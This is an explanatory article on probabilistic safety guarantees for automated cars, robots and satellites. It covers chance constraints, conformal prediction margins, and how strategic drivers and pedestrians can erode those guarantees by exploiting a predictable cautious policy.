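# Probabilistic safety guarantees when the uncertainty comes from strategic agents

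## What a probabilistic safety guarantee promises

A probabilistic safety guarantee states that a system will do harm with no more than a small, specified probability. Engineers attach such guarantees to robots, self-driving cars and satellites, mostly because guaranteeing against all possible harm tends to make a system useless. A car that had to stay clear of every spot a pedestrian could reach in the next five seconds would never get through a busy crossing, since anyone on the kerb can step off it. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), a paper on driving close to human-driven cars, describes the same choice. The designer can make the car avoid every position the other car has any probability of occupying, or can allow rare violations and specify how rare they must be.

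The probability in these guarantees is calculated with methods from control engineering and statistics, which model the people around the system as a source of random error. Game theory is also relevant because it models those people as agents who choose their actions according to what they gain.

### The chance constraint

Engineers write the requirement as a chance constraint:

P(unsafe) ≤ ε

P stands for probability, taken over everything the designer does not control. For a car near a crossing, that is mainly where the pedestrian will walk. The designer has to define the event "unsafe" exactly. The risk tolerance, ε (epsilon), is a small number the designer chooses. A value of 0.05 permits one unsafe trip in twenty, and 0.001 permits one in a thousand. Papers on conformal prediction usually write the risk tolerance as α, and robotics papers often write it as δ.

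*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) defines the event for a car and a pedestrian. At time t the car is at x and the pedestrian at y, the distance between them is c(x, y), and the car must keep a gap of at least b. The shortfall is b − c(x, y), which is positive only when the car is too close. Let H be the largest shortfall over the whole trip. The trip is safe if H ≤ 0, and the chance constraint becomes P(H ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε. With b at one metre and ε at 0.05, the car must complete at least 95% of its trips without coming within a metre of the pedestrian. A pass at 90 centimetres makes a trip unsafe even if nobody gets hurt. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions in every situation. Among the policies that satisfy the chance constraint, the planner looks for the one that uses the least time,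 energy or whatever else the designer wants to minimize.

The strength of the guarantee depends a good deal on whether ε applies to a whole trip or a single moment. The planner in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) caps the collision probability separately at each time step. A car that checks twice a second and accepts a 1% risk at each check takes 60 such risks in half a minute. Without further information, we can conclude only that the collision probability over that half-minute is at most 60%. This follows from Boole's inequality, under which the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Designers also use the inequality to set the limit for each step. To keep the collision probability over a 30-step trip to at most 5%, they allow each step 0.05/30, or about 0.17%.

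### A margin from an assumed distribution

A computer cannot easily plan with a probability inside a constraint, so designers replace it with a distance. The older way to find that distance is to assume a distribution for the prediction error. Suppose software predicts where the pedestrian will be, and the real position, measured along the line to the car, differs from the prediction by an error that follows a Gaussian (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Then the car keeps its gap b with probability 1 − ε if it plans to stay at least

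b + Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) · σ

from the predicted position. Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) is a quantile: the number of standard deviations below which a share 1 − ε of a Gaussian lies. It is 1.64 for ε = 0.05, 2.33 for 0.01 and 3.09 for 0.001. With a gap of one metre and σ of half a metre, the car must plan for 1.82, 2.16 or 2.55 metres. No probability remains in the formula, and the planner only has to compare distances.

Li, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Hierarchical Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, use this margin for a simulated car on highways and in towns. Their software gives each surrounding vehicle nine possible manoeuvres (keep lane, move left or move right, each at steady speed, accelerating or braking), drops those with a low estimated probability, and predicts a Gaussian-distributed position for each of the rest. The car must keep its margin from all of these predicted positions. The tolerance ε therefore covers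 the scatter around the retained manoeuvres but not the chance that a driver picks a discarded one. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) applies an equivalent formula to a robot among pedestrians.

A robot makes slower progress when it knows less about where a pedestrian is heading, because σ grows and the margin grows with it. *Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2025) describes the result as earlier reactions, wider berths and longer paths. The margin also depends on a strong assumption, that prediction errors are Gaussian. Tightening the tolerance from one in twenty to one in a thousand adds only about one and a half standard deviations to the margin, which is right if large errors are as rare as a Gaussian implies. If people swerve or bolt more often than that, the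 true risk is higher than ε.

### A margin from past errors

Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to build a region that contains the next outcome with a stated probability, without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out its mathematics in a 2005 book. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) dates the simplest version, split conformal prediction, to 2002.

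1. Divide the recordings of past pedestrians into two parts, and build the predictor on the first part only.
2. Run the predictor on the N recordings in the second part, the calibration set. For each, note one error: the largest distance, at any moment of the walk, between the predicted and the real position.
3. Sort the N errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the error ranked ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". This is the radius.
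5. For a new pedestrian, draw a tube of that radius around the predicted path, and keep the car at least the gap b away from the tube.

With 99 recordings and a tolerance of 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the radius is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.7 metres and the gap is one metre, the car stays at least 1.7 metres from the predicted position at every moment.

To prove this, we rank the new pedestrian's error, which is still unknown, by size among the 99 old ones. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places (ignoring ties), so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. This happens exactly when the new error is no larger than the 90th smallest old error, which means that the pedestrian stays inside the tube. The formula uses N+1 because the new case counts too. Statisticians call the share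 of cases in which the outcome falls inside the region its coverage. Here coverage is at least 1 − ε, whatever the shape of the error distribution and however bad the predictor. If a poor predictor makes large errors, the 90th smallest is large too, and the car stays very far from the pedestrian.

The proof requires exchangeability, which Angelopoulos and colleagues explain informally as a sequence being equally likely to appear in any order. Formally, shuffling the cases leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If someone mixed the new recording in with the 99 others, nobody could tell which one was new. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Recordings from a quiet car park would not be exchangeable with a new recording of a pedestrian outside a school at closing time.

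Small tolerances need a lot of data. If the rank in step 4 exceeds N, there is no error at that rank and the radius becomes infinite. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey for control engineers, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) show that N must therefore be at least (1−ε)/ε. That is 9 recordings for a tolerance of 0.1, 19 for 0.05, 999 for 0.001 and 999,999 for one in a million.

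The survey also explains that the 90% is an average over many repetitions of the entire procedure, each with a fresh calibration set. A team usually has only one set of 99 recordings, which may happen to contain unusually steady walkers. If the error distribution is continuous, the actual coverage varies across calibration sets according to a beta distribution with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about three percentage points for 99 recordings, or about one for 999. A designer who wants to be nearly sure of 90% coverage from a single set can use a higher percentile of the errors. With 1,000 recordings, using roughly the 94th percentile instead of the 90th gives at least 90% coverage in 95 out of 100 calibration sets.

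*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test on a simulated car. In the driving simulator CARLA, the car crossed an intersection where four pedestrians walked at random speeds between random points. The team trained the predictor on 1,000 recordings, calibrated it on 1,500 more, and kept 100 for the test. They divided a 5% tolerance over 30 time steps, about 0.17% each, and computed a separate radius for each step. At that tolerance, the formula sets the radius to the second largest of the 1,500 calibration errors. The car broke its distance rule in one of 100 runs, while the theory allowed about five.

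The match with the theory is looser than that figure suggests, because the team took two shortcuts. It used the smallest of several candidate radii for each look-ahead time, and it let the planner relax the distance rule where it might otherwise have found no plan. The proof also assumes that the car's driving does not change how the pedestrians walk.

Dividing the tolerance over time steps makes the predicted circles larger than necessary. Boole's inequality adds up the risks as if each step failed on a different trip, but a pedestrian who has strayed from the prediction at one step has usually still strayed at the next. In a second experiment by the same team, with three simulated pedestrians and again a 5% tolerance, 498 of 500 walks stayed inside every predicted circle. That is 99.6% coverage when only 95% was required, and the car takes larger detours as a result. Recording only the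 largest error of each walk, as in step 2 above, avoids this division.

### Where such guarantees are in use

The largest working example is SpaceX's Starlink satellite fleet. In a report to the US Federal Communications Commission, SpaceX (2026) states that its satellites manoeuvre whenever the probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, and gives the industry standard as 1 in 10,000, more than 300 times as high. Using this threshold and some additional rules about miss distance, the satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, an article on Space.com, reports that an autonomous system starts the manoeuvres without a controller approving each one, and put the fleet at more than 10,000 satellites in June 2026. The threshold applies to each close approach, so it does not by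 itself bound the risk to the whole fleet over a year. The protection it gives also depends on the σ used to calculate the collision probability. SpaceX complains that some operators publish error estimates too small to cover where their satellites actually go.

Road regulators have not settled on a numerical safety threshold. United Nations rules reported by UN News (2026) in June require manufacturers to demonstrate that an automated driving system poses "no unreasonable risk", to run audited safety management and to keep monitoring performance once the cars are on the road. The law firm Sidley notes that the draft of the accompanying technical regulation sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. So a manufacturer may use a chance constraint as part of its evidence, but the draft does not specify ε.

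Most of the rest is research. Li, Liu and Chen's driving planner has run only in simulation. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (November 2026) applied the method to radiotherapy planning, using a predicted radiation dose instead of a predicted path.

### Two cars at a narrow bridge

So far, the pedestrian has not needed to have goals, but game theory starts with agents that do. A strategic agent chooses its behaviour for its own benefit, taking the policies of others into account. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one agent.

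Suppose two drivers, A and B, reach opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. Each can go or wait. If one goes and the other waits, the driver who crosses first gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both wait, each gets 0. If both go, they collide and each gets −10. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
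| **A goes** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

An agent's best response is the behaviour that serves it best, given what the others do. If B goes, A's best response is to wait, since a payoff of 1 is better than −10. If B waits, A's best response is to go, since 3 is better than 0. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by changing its policy alone. The two obvious equilibria at the bridge are A going while B waits and B going while A waits. Both avoid the crash, but each driver prefers the one in which they go.

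In a third equilibrium, the drivers choose at random. Each goes with probability 3/14, which makes the other's expected payoff the same for going as for waiting, so neither has a reason to prefer one. They collide in (3/14)², or 4.6%, of their meetings. If the payoff from a crash is −100 instead of −10, the collision probability falls below 0.1%. These probabilities come from the drivers' payoffs, whereas the ones above come from a record of past errors.

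Drivers who meet often tend to settle on a convention about who yields. Satellite operators face a choice between holding course and moving aside much like the one at the bridge, and they sometimes write their conventions down. When another company's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, SpaceX typically agrees that the other company will handle avoidance well ahead of the closest approach and that Starlink will take over shortly before it. Outside such agreements, SpaceX counted fewer than 20 times in six months when another satellite moved for one of its own. Different thresholds could explain this without anyone taking advantage, since a fleet that moves at a collision risk of 3 in 10 million will usually have moved before an operator with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 sees any reason to.

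The table assumes that both drivers choose at once. In leader-follower play, also called Stackelberg play, one agent commits first and the other sees the commitment before choosing a best response. If A leads and commits to going, B waits, and A gets 3. If A commits to waiting, B goes, and A gets 1. Driver A therefore does best by committing to go, provided B sees the commitment in time and believes A will not back down.

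## Why the guarantee depends on how others respond

At the narrow bridge, driver B waits once A has visibly committed to going. An automated car's policy is also a commitment, and other drivers can learn it by watching the car. This is a problem for a guarantee that engineers calculated from how those drivers behaved earlier. The argument has four steps:

1. Engineers calculate the probability in a chance constraint from a particular distribution of other people's behaviour.
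2. They recorded that behaviour while the car followed an earlier policy, or before it was on the road at all.
3. Other people see the new policy in action, and some of them gain by changing how they behave around the car.
4. So the probability of harm under the new policy need not be the stated one.

A chance constraint requires P(unsafe) ≤ ε, where the probability here is taken over how others behave. Let D(π) be the distribution of their behaviour when the car follows policy π. If D(π) changes with π, it is called a policy-dependent distribution. The designer then needs the constraint to hold under D(new policy), but has only recordings from D(old policy).

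Old recordings are hard to avoid because adding a safety margin changes the car's policy. Engineers often make the first recordings with a car that has no margin, then calculate one from the prediction errors, which makes the car drive differently. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call the resulting change in other agents' behaviour an endogenous distribution shift, meaning that the controller update causes it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the right margin depends on how pedestrians behave, which depends on how the car drives, which depends on the margin. The problem arises even among robots on the same team. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that new margins can invalidate a calibrated guarantee because they change the robots' paths.

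Step 3 is a claim about payoffs. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024), in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, write a strategic agent's choice as the behaviour x′ that maximizes

u(x′) − c(x, x′)

where u is the benefit of the new behaviour and c is the cost of switching to it from the usual behaviour x. For a driver thinking of squeezing into a tighter gap, the benefit is a place further ahead and the main cost is the risk of a crash. A car that reliably brakes lowers that cost. Drivers don't need to study the car's software to find this out, since they only have to cut in front of it a few times. Step 3 fails where people cannot recognise the car, meet it too rarely to learn anything, or have nothing to gain.

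So the stated probability need not hold, but the risk could rise, fall or stay the same. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) proves that coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the distribution in the recordings and the one the system meets. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any single event. If coverage was 95% and the distance is 0.03, coverage is still at least 92%. To use this limit, the designer has to know the distance, which requires knowing roughly how others will respond.

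Without that knowledge there may be no useful guarantee. Mahrous and Di Pietro describe the strength of the response with a number L, where the distribution moves at most L times as far as the predictor does. They consider the point at which the predictor and the behaviour it brings about have both settled. If L can be 1 or more, no method that works from a finite amount of data can promise the stated coverage in every such environment and still produce regions that rule anything out. Their proof compares two worlds. In one, an event always happens slightly more often than the current forecast implies, and in the other slightly less often. If someone keeps correcting the forecast, it ends up near 100% in the first world and near 0% in the second. But at any given forecast the two worlds look almost identical, so a limited sample cannot show which one it came from. This is a worst-case result,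 and a particular road with a high L might still be predictable. The response also depends on the cost of adjusting, and in their model of people who adjust to a classifier, halving that cost doubles the adjustment.

### Four causes of one short gap

Suppose another car pulls in two seconds ahead of an automated car. The driver may have misjudged the distance. Such errors are noise, meaning they would happen equally often whatever policy the automated car followed, so their frequency in old recordings is still correct.

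Or the driver may habitually change lanes whenever there is a two-second space in the next one. This driver is a reactive agent, which follows a fixed rule for responding to what it sees others do, without trying to gain from their policy. If the automated car starts leaving more space, more drivers like this will pull in. The old recordings will then no longer show how drivers behave, but new ones made under the new policy would, for as long as that policy stayed the same.

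A strategic agent pulls in front of the car because she has learned that this model always brakes. She wants to save a few seconds without causing a crash, and she would not have tried it in front of a human driver. Even new recordings of driver behavior go out of date as more drivers learn that the car always brakes.

Finally, the driver may resent automated cars and want to make this one brake hard. He is an adversarial agent, a strategic agent whose benefit is the other party's loss. He looks for the manoeuvres the car handles worst, so their rarity in the past is weak evidence that he won't use them.

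A single recording of the gap would look the same in all four cases. The differences appear only when the car's policy changes or people have had time to get used to it.

### An invented example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, drivers pull in ahead of an automated car. The gap is the time the automated car needs to reach the spot where the other car pulled in. In the recordings, the gaps that drivers accept follow a Gaussian with a mean of 4 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds. The automated car can handle any gap of 2.14 seconds or more. That limit is about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so each cut-in has a 1% chance of leaving too short a gap, and the designer certifies the car at ε = 0.01.

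Once the car is on the road, drivers learn that it yields, and the mean gap falls to 3.4 seconds. The standard deviation stays the same, so 2.14 seconds is now less than 1.6 standard deviations below the mean, and the risk is about 5.8%. The car has the same software, sensors and brakes, and the original calculation was correct for the drivers in the recordings.

A stricter tolerance does not protect against this. The same shift in the mean has the following effect on cars certified at three different levels:

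| Certified risk per cut-in | Shortest gap the car can handle | Risk after the mean falls to 3.4 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.68 s | 18.5% |
| 1% | 2.14 s | 5.8% |
| 0.1% | 1.53 s | 1.0% |

The strictest car is still the safest of the three, but its certificate is wrong by the largest factor, nearly ten. This is because a small tolerance depends on the far tail of the distribution, where a modest shift in the mean causes the largest relative change in probability.

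The risk can exceed the tolerance even if only some drivers learn. If one driver in five moves to the lower mean and the rest carry on as before, the risk is about 2%, twice the tolerance. Csillag and colleagues advise designers to allow for a range of responses, from no change to a fully calculated response.

The example also shows how loose the general limit proved by Mahrous and Di Pietro can be. The two bell curves are 0.29 apart in total variation, so the limit allows a risk of up to 30%. The true risk is 5.8%, but a 30% bound is too loose to certify a car.

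### Three kinds of failure

In the example, the risk exceeds ε. Binny and Dixit found something similar in a simulation of three vehicles that predicted and avoided one another. They calibrated the margins once, allowing 10% of positions to fall outside the predicted regions, but 40.4% did, about four times as many. The margins still greatly reduced collisions, which ended 2.3% of the runs, compared with 35% when the vehicles used no margins.

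A guarantee can also fail by leaving the car without a usable plan. In a simulation with two vehicles, Binny and Dixit allowed 15% of positions to fall outside the regions, and only 0.3% did. There were no collisions, but the vehicle with the margins strayed about twice as far from its intended path as it did with repeated recalibration, and sometimes the two vehicles blocked each other completely. The vehicle reached its goal without a collision in 90.5% of runs, against 96.5% with repeated recalibration. In the extreme case, no plan satisfies the constraint. The car can then stop, which may be fine in a car park but is dangerous on a motorway. The safety proofs in the survey by Lindemann and colleagues assume that the planner finds a safe plan whenever it needs one, and the survey describes ensuring this as an open problem.

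Third, the guarantee can hold for each encounter while the number of encounters grows. Suppose drivers still leave gaps with a mean of 4 seconds, but cut in more often because the car always lets them. Each cut-in still carries a 1% risk, but the car meets more unsafe gaps per day because the guarantee doesn't limit the number of cut-ins. An auditor who compared the failure rate per cut-in with ε would miss this increase.

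### Can the prediction include the car's own plan?

Other road users respond to an automated car, and some prediction software accounts for this by predicting where a driver will go *if* the car carries out a particular plan. *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) lists several such predictors, including M2I, which treats one vehicle in a pair as the influencer and the other as the reactor, and predicts the reactor's path from the influencer's. In *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025), a learned model of driver behaviour runs inside a traffic simulation, where the simulated drivers respond at each step to the car's planned path and to one another. The method in *SPARC* (2024) predicts and calibrates on the joint state of the controlled system and the other agent, so the other agent's predicted response can vary with the controlled system's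 position.

If this worked completely, it would defeat the argument at step 2, because the distribution would no longer be tied to the old policy. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt among these methods, and it computes a new margin for every plan. The robot first plans a path through a crowd with no margin. A simulator runs the crowd several times with the robot on that path, and the prediction errors in those runs give a conformal margin. The robot then plans again with that margin, the simulator runs again with the new path, and the loop repeats until the plan and the margin settle or it reaches its limit. The simulated pedestrians follow ORCA, a standard rule by which each one heads for a goal at a velocity that avoids everyone else. They only react, and their rule stays the same however often they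 meet the robot.

*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) assumes that a new policy changes which situations the car gets into, but not the distribution of the prediction error in any given situation. This assumption can fail because real people remember earlier encounters. In the cut-in example, the speeds and distances are the same before and after drivers learn what the car will do, and the car plans to yield both times. A predictor given all of this would still put the mean gap at 4 seconds, because that is how drivers responded before they learned.

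*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's responses stay fixed. Each participant met an automated car 36 times in a driving simulation, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car treated every meeting as a new leader-follower game in which it led, and it was rewarded for slowing the human down. Forty-five people took part online, choosing from a menu whether to yield or pass, and ten drove with a steering wheel and pedals. In the last encounter, the online participants passed the car significantly more often than in the first, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded to begin with. The drivers also made significantly more headway in the last encounter than in the first. They had practised without the automated car until they reached expert scores,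 so growing skill probably does not explain the change.

This is good evidence that people learn across encounters, though it comes from small groups in a simulator. The car in the experiment was pushy, so the results do not show that people take advantage of caution. Sagheb and colleagues suggest that a car that always yields may lead people to drive aggressively around it, but testing that would require studies of cautious vehicles on real roads.

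Conditional prediction could also use what each driver has learned from past encounters, along with the situation and the plan. Sagheb and colleagues build a similar model, in which a person has a hidden strategy that changes with what the robot does. But to issue a guarantee before launch, the designer would need data on drivers who are already used to the new policy. No such drivers exist yet, so the guarantee would depend on a theory of how people learn.

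### Do cautious cars change how people behave?

Lindemann and colleagues make a different objection in their survey. They accept that a pedestrian's behaviour can depend on the car, and they write the pedestrian's next position as where the pedestrian would have gone anyway plus a response to the car. But they argue that this response is usually small when the car keeps conservative margins, so they do not expect guarantees to "degrade dramatically". *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction* (2023) uses the same reasoning to justify assuming that others' behaviour does not depend on the car at all.

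This objection has some merit. A pedestrian has no reason to step aside for a car that stays ten metres away. A six-drone simulation by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also fits the objection, since the drone under test never collided even when the team had calibrated its margin only once. The team's explanation is that the other five had trained in a group where every drone tried to avoid collisions, so a change in one drone's policy barely affected them.

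A simulation of a car and a pedestrian, in a paper Lindemann co-wrote, suggests the opposite. The pedestrian veers away from the car, and the predictor leaves this out by design. The team required 90% of walks to stay inside the predicted tube, but with a single calibration almost none did. The planner kept the car at least 1.34 units from the pedestrian's predicted position throughout (a required gap of 0.8 plus a margin of 0.54). By the paper's formula, a pedestrian at that distance still veers away at a speed of 0.36, compared with an ordinary walking speed of 0.5.

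So a cautious margin does not guarantee a small response. But the team chose how strongly the simulated pedestrians veer, so the simulation is not evidence of how strongly real pedestrians react. A pedestrian can also leave the tube without being hit, and one who leaves it by moving away from the car is usually safer.

I think the objection's more basic weakness is that it covers only one type of response. The response term represents reactions such as veering to avoid a collision, and caution reduces it because people don't need to avoid a distant car. But a strategic driver responds to the caution itself. The driver can move into the space a careful car leaves in front, and the car's reliable braking makes this less risky. Wider margins could therefore reduce avoidance reactions while increasing exploitation, which means gaining an advantage over the car by relying on how its policy responds.

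Only measurement can settle which effect is larger. Lindemann and colleagues point out that the shift is measurable, and cite a result in which the loss of coverage grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. A company could record how people behave around its cars before and after a change of policy, on the same roads and at the same times of day. It would have to keep recording for months, since the first week would show people's reactions but little of their learning. It could also compare cars that drivers can recognise as automated with cars that they can't. If short gaps became more common only around the recognisable cars, heavier traffic would be an unlikely explanation. If the distribution of gaps stayed the same after months of exposure, the objection would be right for those roads and that policy.

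The amount of data needed depends on what the company measures. In the invented example, 50 gaps from each period would normally be enough to detect a 0.6-second fall in the mean gap. If only one driver in five had learned, and the risk had risen from 1% to 2%, the company would need more than 2,000 cut-ins from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise by counting unsafe gaps.

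## How a predictable cautious policy invites exploitation

The cut-in example was based on the assumption that drivers accept shorter gaps once they know a car will yield. Whether this benefits them depends on how much they gain by going first and how much they could lose in a crash. Pedestrians face the same choice at a crosswalk, where the calculation is simpler because only they are likely to be hurt.

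### Chicken at a crosswalk

The narrow bridge is a slower version of chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), a summary of the journal article "Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities", applies the game to crosswalks. It points out that pedestrians on most streets yield to cars even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and any given driver might be drunk or distracted. An automated car won't be drunk or distracted, and it obeys the law, so a pedestrian who leaves it room to brake can step out and expect it to stop.

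We can write the pedestrian's choice as a threshold. Let p be the chance that the car fails to stop, g the gain from crossing first, and L the loss if the car hits the pedestrian. Waiting counts as zero. On average, stepping out is worth

(1 − p) · g − p · L

which is positive when

p < g/(g + L)

With human drivers, p is high enough that most pedestrians wait. Drivers' lapses are dangerous, but they also deter pedestrians from stepping out, and a car without lapses lacks that deterrent.

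### A more reliable car that hits more people

With the invented values g = 1 and L = 10,000, the threshold is 1 in 10,001. If cars fail to stop once in 1,000 times, stepping out is worth about −9, so a rational pedestrian waits. We assume that one pedestrian in 1,000 steps out anyway. If a new car fails to stop only once in 100,000 times, stepping out is worth about +0.9, and everyone steps out.

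The table assumes that one pedestrian is waiting each time a car passes, and that a car passes 200 of them on a trip.

| | Old car | New car, if people behave as before | New car, once people adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the car fails to stop | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Share of pedestrians who step out | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | all |
| Risk of a collision per passing car | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
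| Risk of a collision per trip | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Average stops per trip | 0.2 | 0.2 | 200 |

A designer who relied on old recordings would forecast the risk in the middle column, but the true risk per trip would be 1,000 times higher. A guarantee about the risk per encounter would still hold, since the new car is 100 times safer each time somebody steps out. But people step out 1,000 times as often, so each trip is ten times as likely to end in a collision as with the old car.

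The car also loses time, since 200 stops of ten seconds each add 33 minutes to the trip. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes Millard-Ball comparing the passenger's experience to "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

Pedestrians are nevertheless better off by their own valuation. Their average payoff per passing car rises from about −0.009 to +0.9, because they all save time and few are hit. A chance constraint limits only the probability of collision, so a regulator who relies on it could reasonably disagree with pedestrians about which car is better.

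Further improvements would eventually reduce the harm. If everyone steps out, the risk per passing car returns to one in a million when the car fails only once in a million times, which makes it 1,000 times as reliable as the old one. A manufacturer that improves its cars in stages could therefore have a period when they are more reliable than before but hit more people.

The switch is abrupt because all the pedestrians in the example have the same g and L. In reality, some have more to gain than others, such as someone late for a train, so the share stepping out would grow gradually. Harm per passing car is that share multiplied by p, so it rises whenever the share grows by a larger factor than p shrinks.

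### Chicken as a sequence of moves

The threshold treats the encounter as a single decision by the pedestrian. In practice, the car and the pedestrian watch each other for a few seconds, and either can slow down or keep going. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) models this as sequential chicken. A car and a pedestrian approach a crossing point at right angles, along paths divided into squares. Each turn, both simultaneously choose to move one square (slow) or two (fast). Both lose a little for every turn the journey takes and a lot if they collide.

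If the car is y squares away and the pedestrian x, their choices lead to one of four new positions:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Car slow** | (y−1, x−1) | (y−1, x−2) |
| **Car fast** | (y−2, x−1) | (y−2, x−2) |

Each new position is a smaller game of the same kind. The solution starts with the positions nearest the crossing point and works outwards, using the value of each smaller game as a payoff in the larger one.

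In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) define a crash as the pedestrian and the vehicle both being at the crossing point or one square short of it. Suppose both are three squares away. If both go fast, they crash on this turn. If both go slow, they crash on the next turn whatever they do. They avoid a crash only if they choose different speeds, and since neither knows what the other will choose, each picks slow or fast with a probability close to one half. A crash is therefore about 50% likely from this position, and both sides take that into account when choosing their speeds a turn earlier.

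Usually one side slows down well before this point while the other keeps going, which settles who crosses first. But Fox and colleagues found that when position is the only signal of intent, optimal play by both sides always includes some chance of a collision.

A car that always yields is not playing this equilibrium. The pedestrian's best response is to walk fast every time, and *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) concludes that the car never makes any progress in a series of such encounters. If the car occasionally kept going, some pedestrians would yield, because the threat of a collision would be credible.

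The equilibrium even favours the car. As at the bridge, each side yields with the probability that leaves the other indifferent between its options, so the pedestrian's potential loss affects how often the car yields. Soni and Fox note that when the pedestrian has more to lose, the car yields less often, while the pedestrian yields as often as before.

But a manufacturer can hardly use this advantage. Camara and Fox say it is unethical to provoke crashes deliberately, and warn that the law might treat a death caused by such programming as premeditated. They propose replacing the threat of a crash with smaller and more frequent penalties, such as driving uncomfortably close.

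### Experiments with sequential chicken

Fox, Camara and their colleagues have tested the model on people in increasingly realistic settings. In an early experiment, pairs of people walked towards each other and negotiated who would pass first. Their choices fitted a model in which a collision was no worse than losing about three seconds. Camara and Fox attribute this to the safety of the laboratory, where people treated the encounter as a contest.

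Virtual reality made people much more careful. In *Evaluating Pedestrian Interaction Preferences with a Game Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle* (Camara, Dickinson and Fox, 2021), volunteers walked across a virtual road while a car controlled by the model approached. In the first experiment, 11 people crossed ahead of the car in 6 of 55 encounters, and in the second, nine people did so in 12 of 130. The fitted value people placed on avoiding a crash, relative to saving time, was now so large that the data could not rule out an infinite one.

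In the third experiment, six people crossed first in 30 of 88 encounters. Camara and colleagues attribute the bolder crossing to the car's ability to slow to 4 km/h, whereas the earlier car never went below 15 km/h. That fits the idea that people push ahead of a vehicle that gives way more. But the third experiment also used a smaller vehicle and a path through a park, so speed may not fully explain the difference.

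None of the three experiments tested exploitation directly. The car never stopped completely, and the researchers did not tell participants that it was automated. In the first experiment, the few people who crossed ahead of the car usually did so after watching how it drove in earlier trials, so they may have learned from its behavior.

Soni and Fox moved the game to a real vehicle, a one-person pod. Twenty-seven people each crossed its path 20 times. For safety, the pod moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the pedestrians had to take small steps to match. A person on board could cut the power at any moment. Pedestrians won 57% of the contested situations, but the experimenter kept adjusting the pod's starting point to make the contests close, so this is not a natural rate.

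The fitted penalty for a crash was again about three seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that this could partly reflect the discomfort of a near miss, and that participants trusted the operator to step in. The operator had to make an emergency stop three times. The participants involved all said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose, and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Three incidents in 540 crossings are only anecdotal evidence, but they show people taking more risk because they could depend on a stop.

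Soni and Fox would expect a real collision to be as bad as losing millions of seconds. In the crosswalk example, L is only 10,000 times g, so if crossing first saves ten seconds, a collision is as bad as losing about 28 hours of the pedestrian's time. If L were three million seconds instead, the threshold would drop to about 1 in 300,000, and pedestrians would still wait for the car that fails once in 100,000 times. The example therefore shows that a more reliable car can cause more harm, but not that cars are already reliable enough for this to happen.

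### Robots that freeze without being exploited

A robot can also get stuck when nobody is trying to exploit it. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem, in which the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe once the surroundings become complex enough. No useful plan then satisfies the chance constraint, so the robot stops or makes a long detour.

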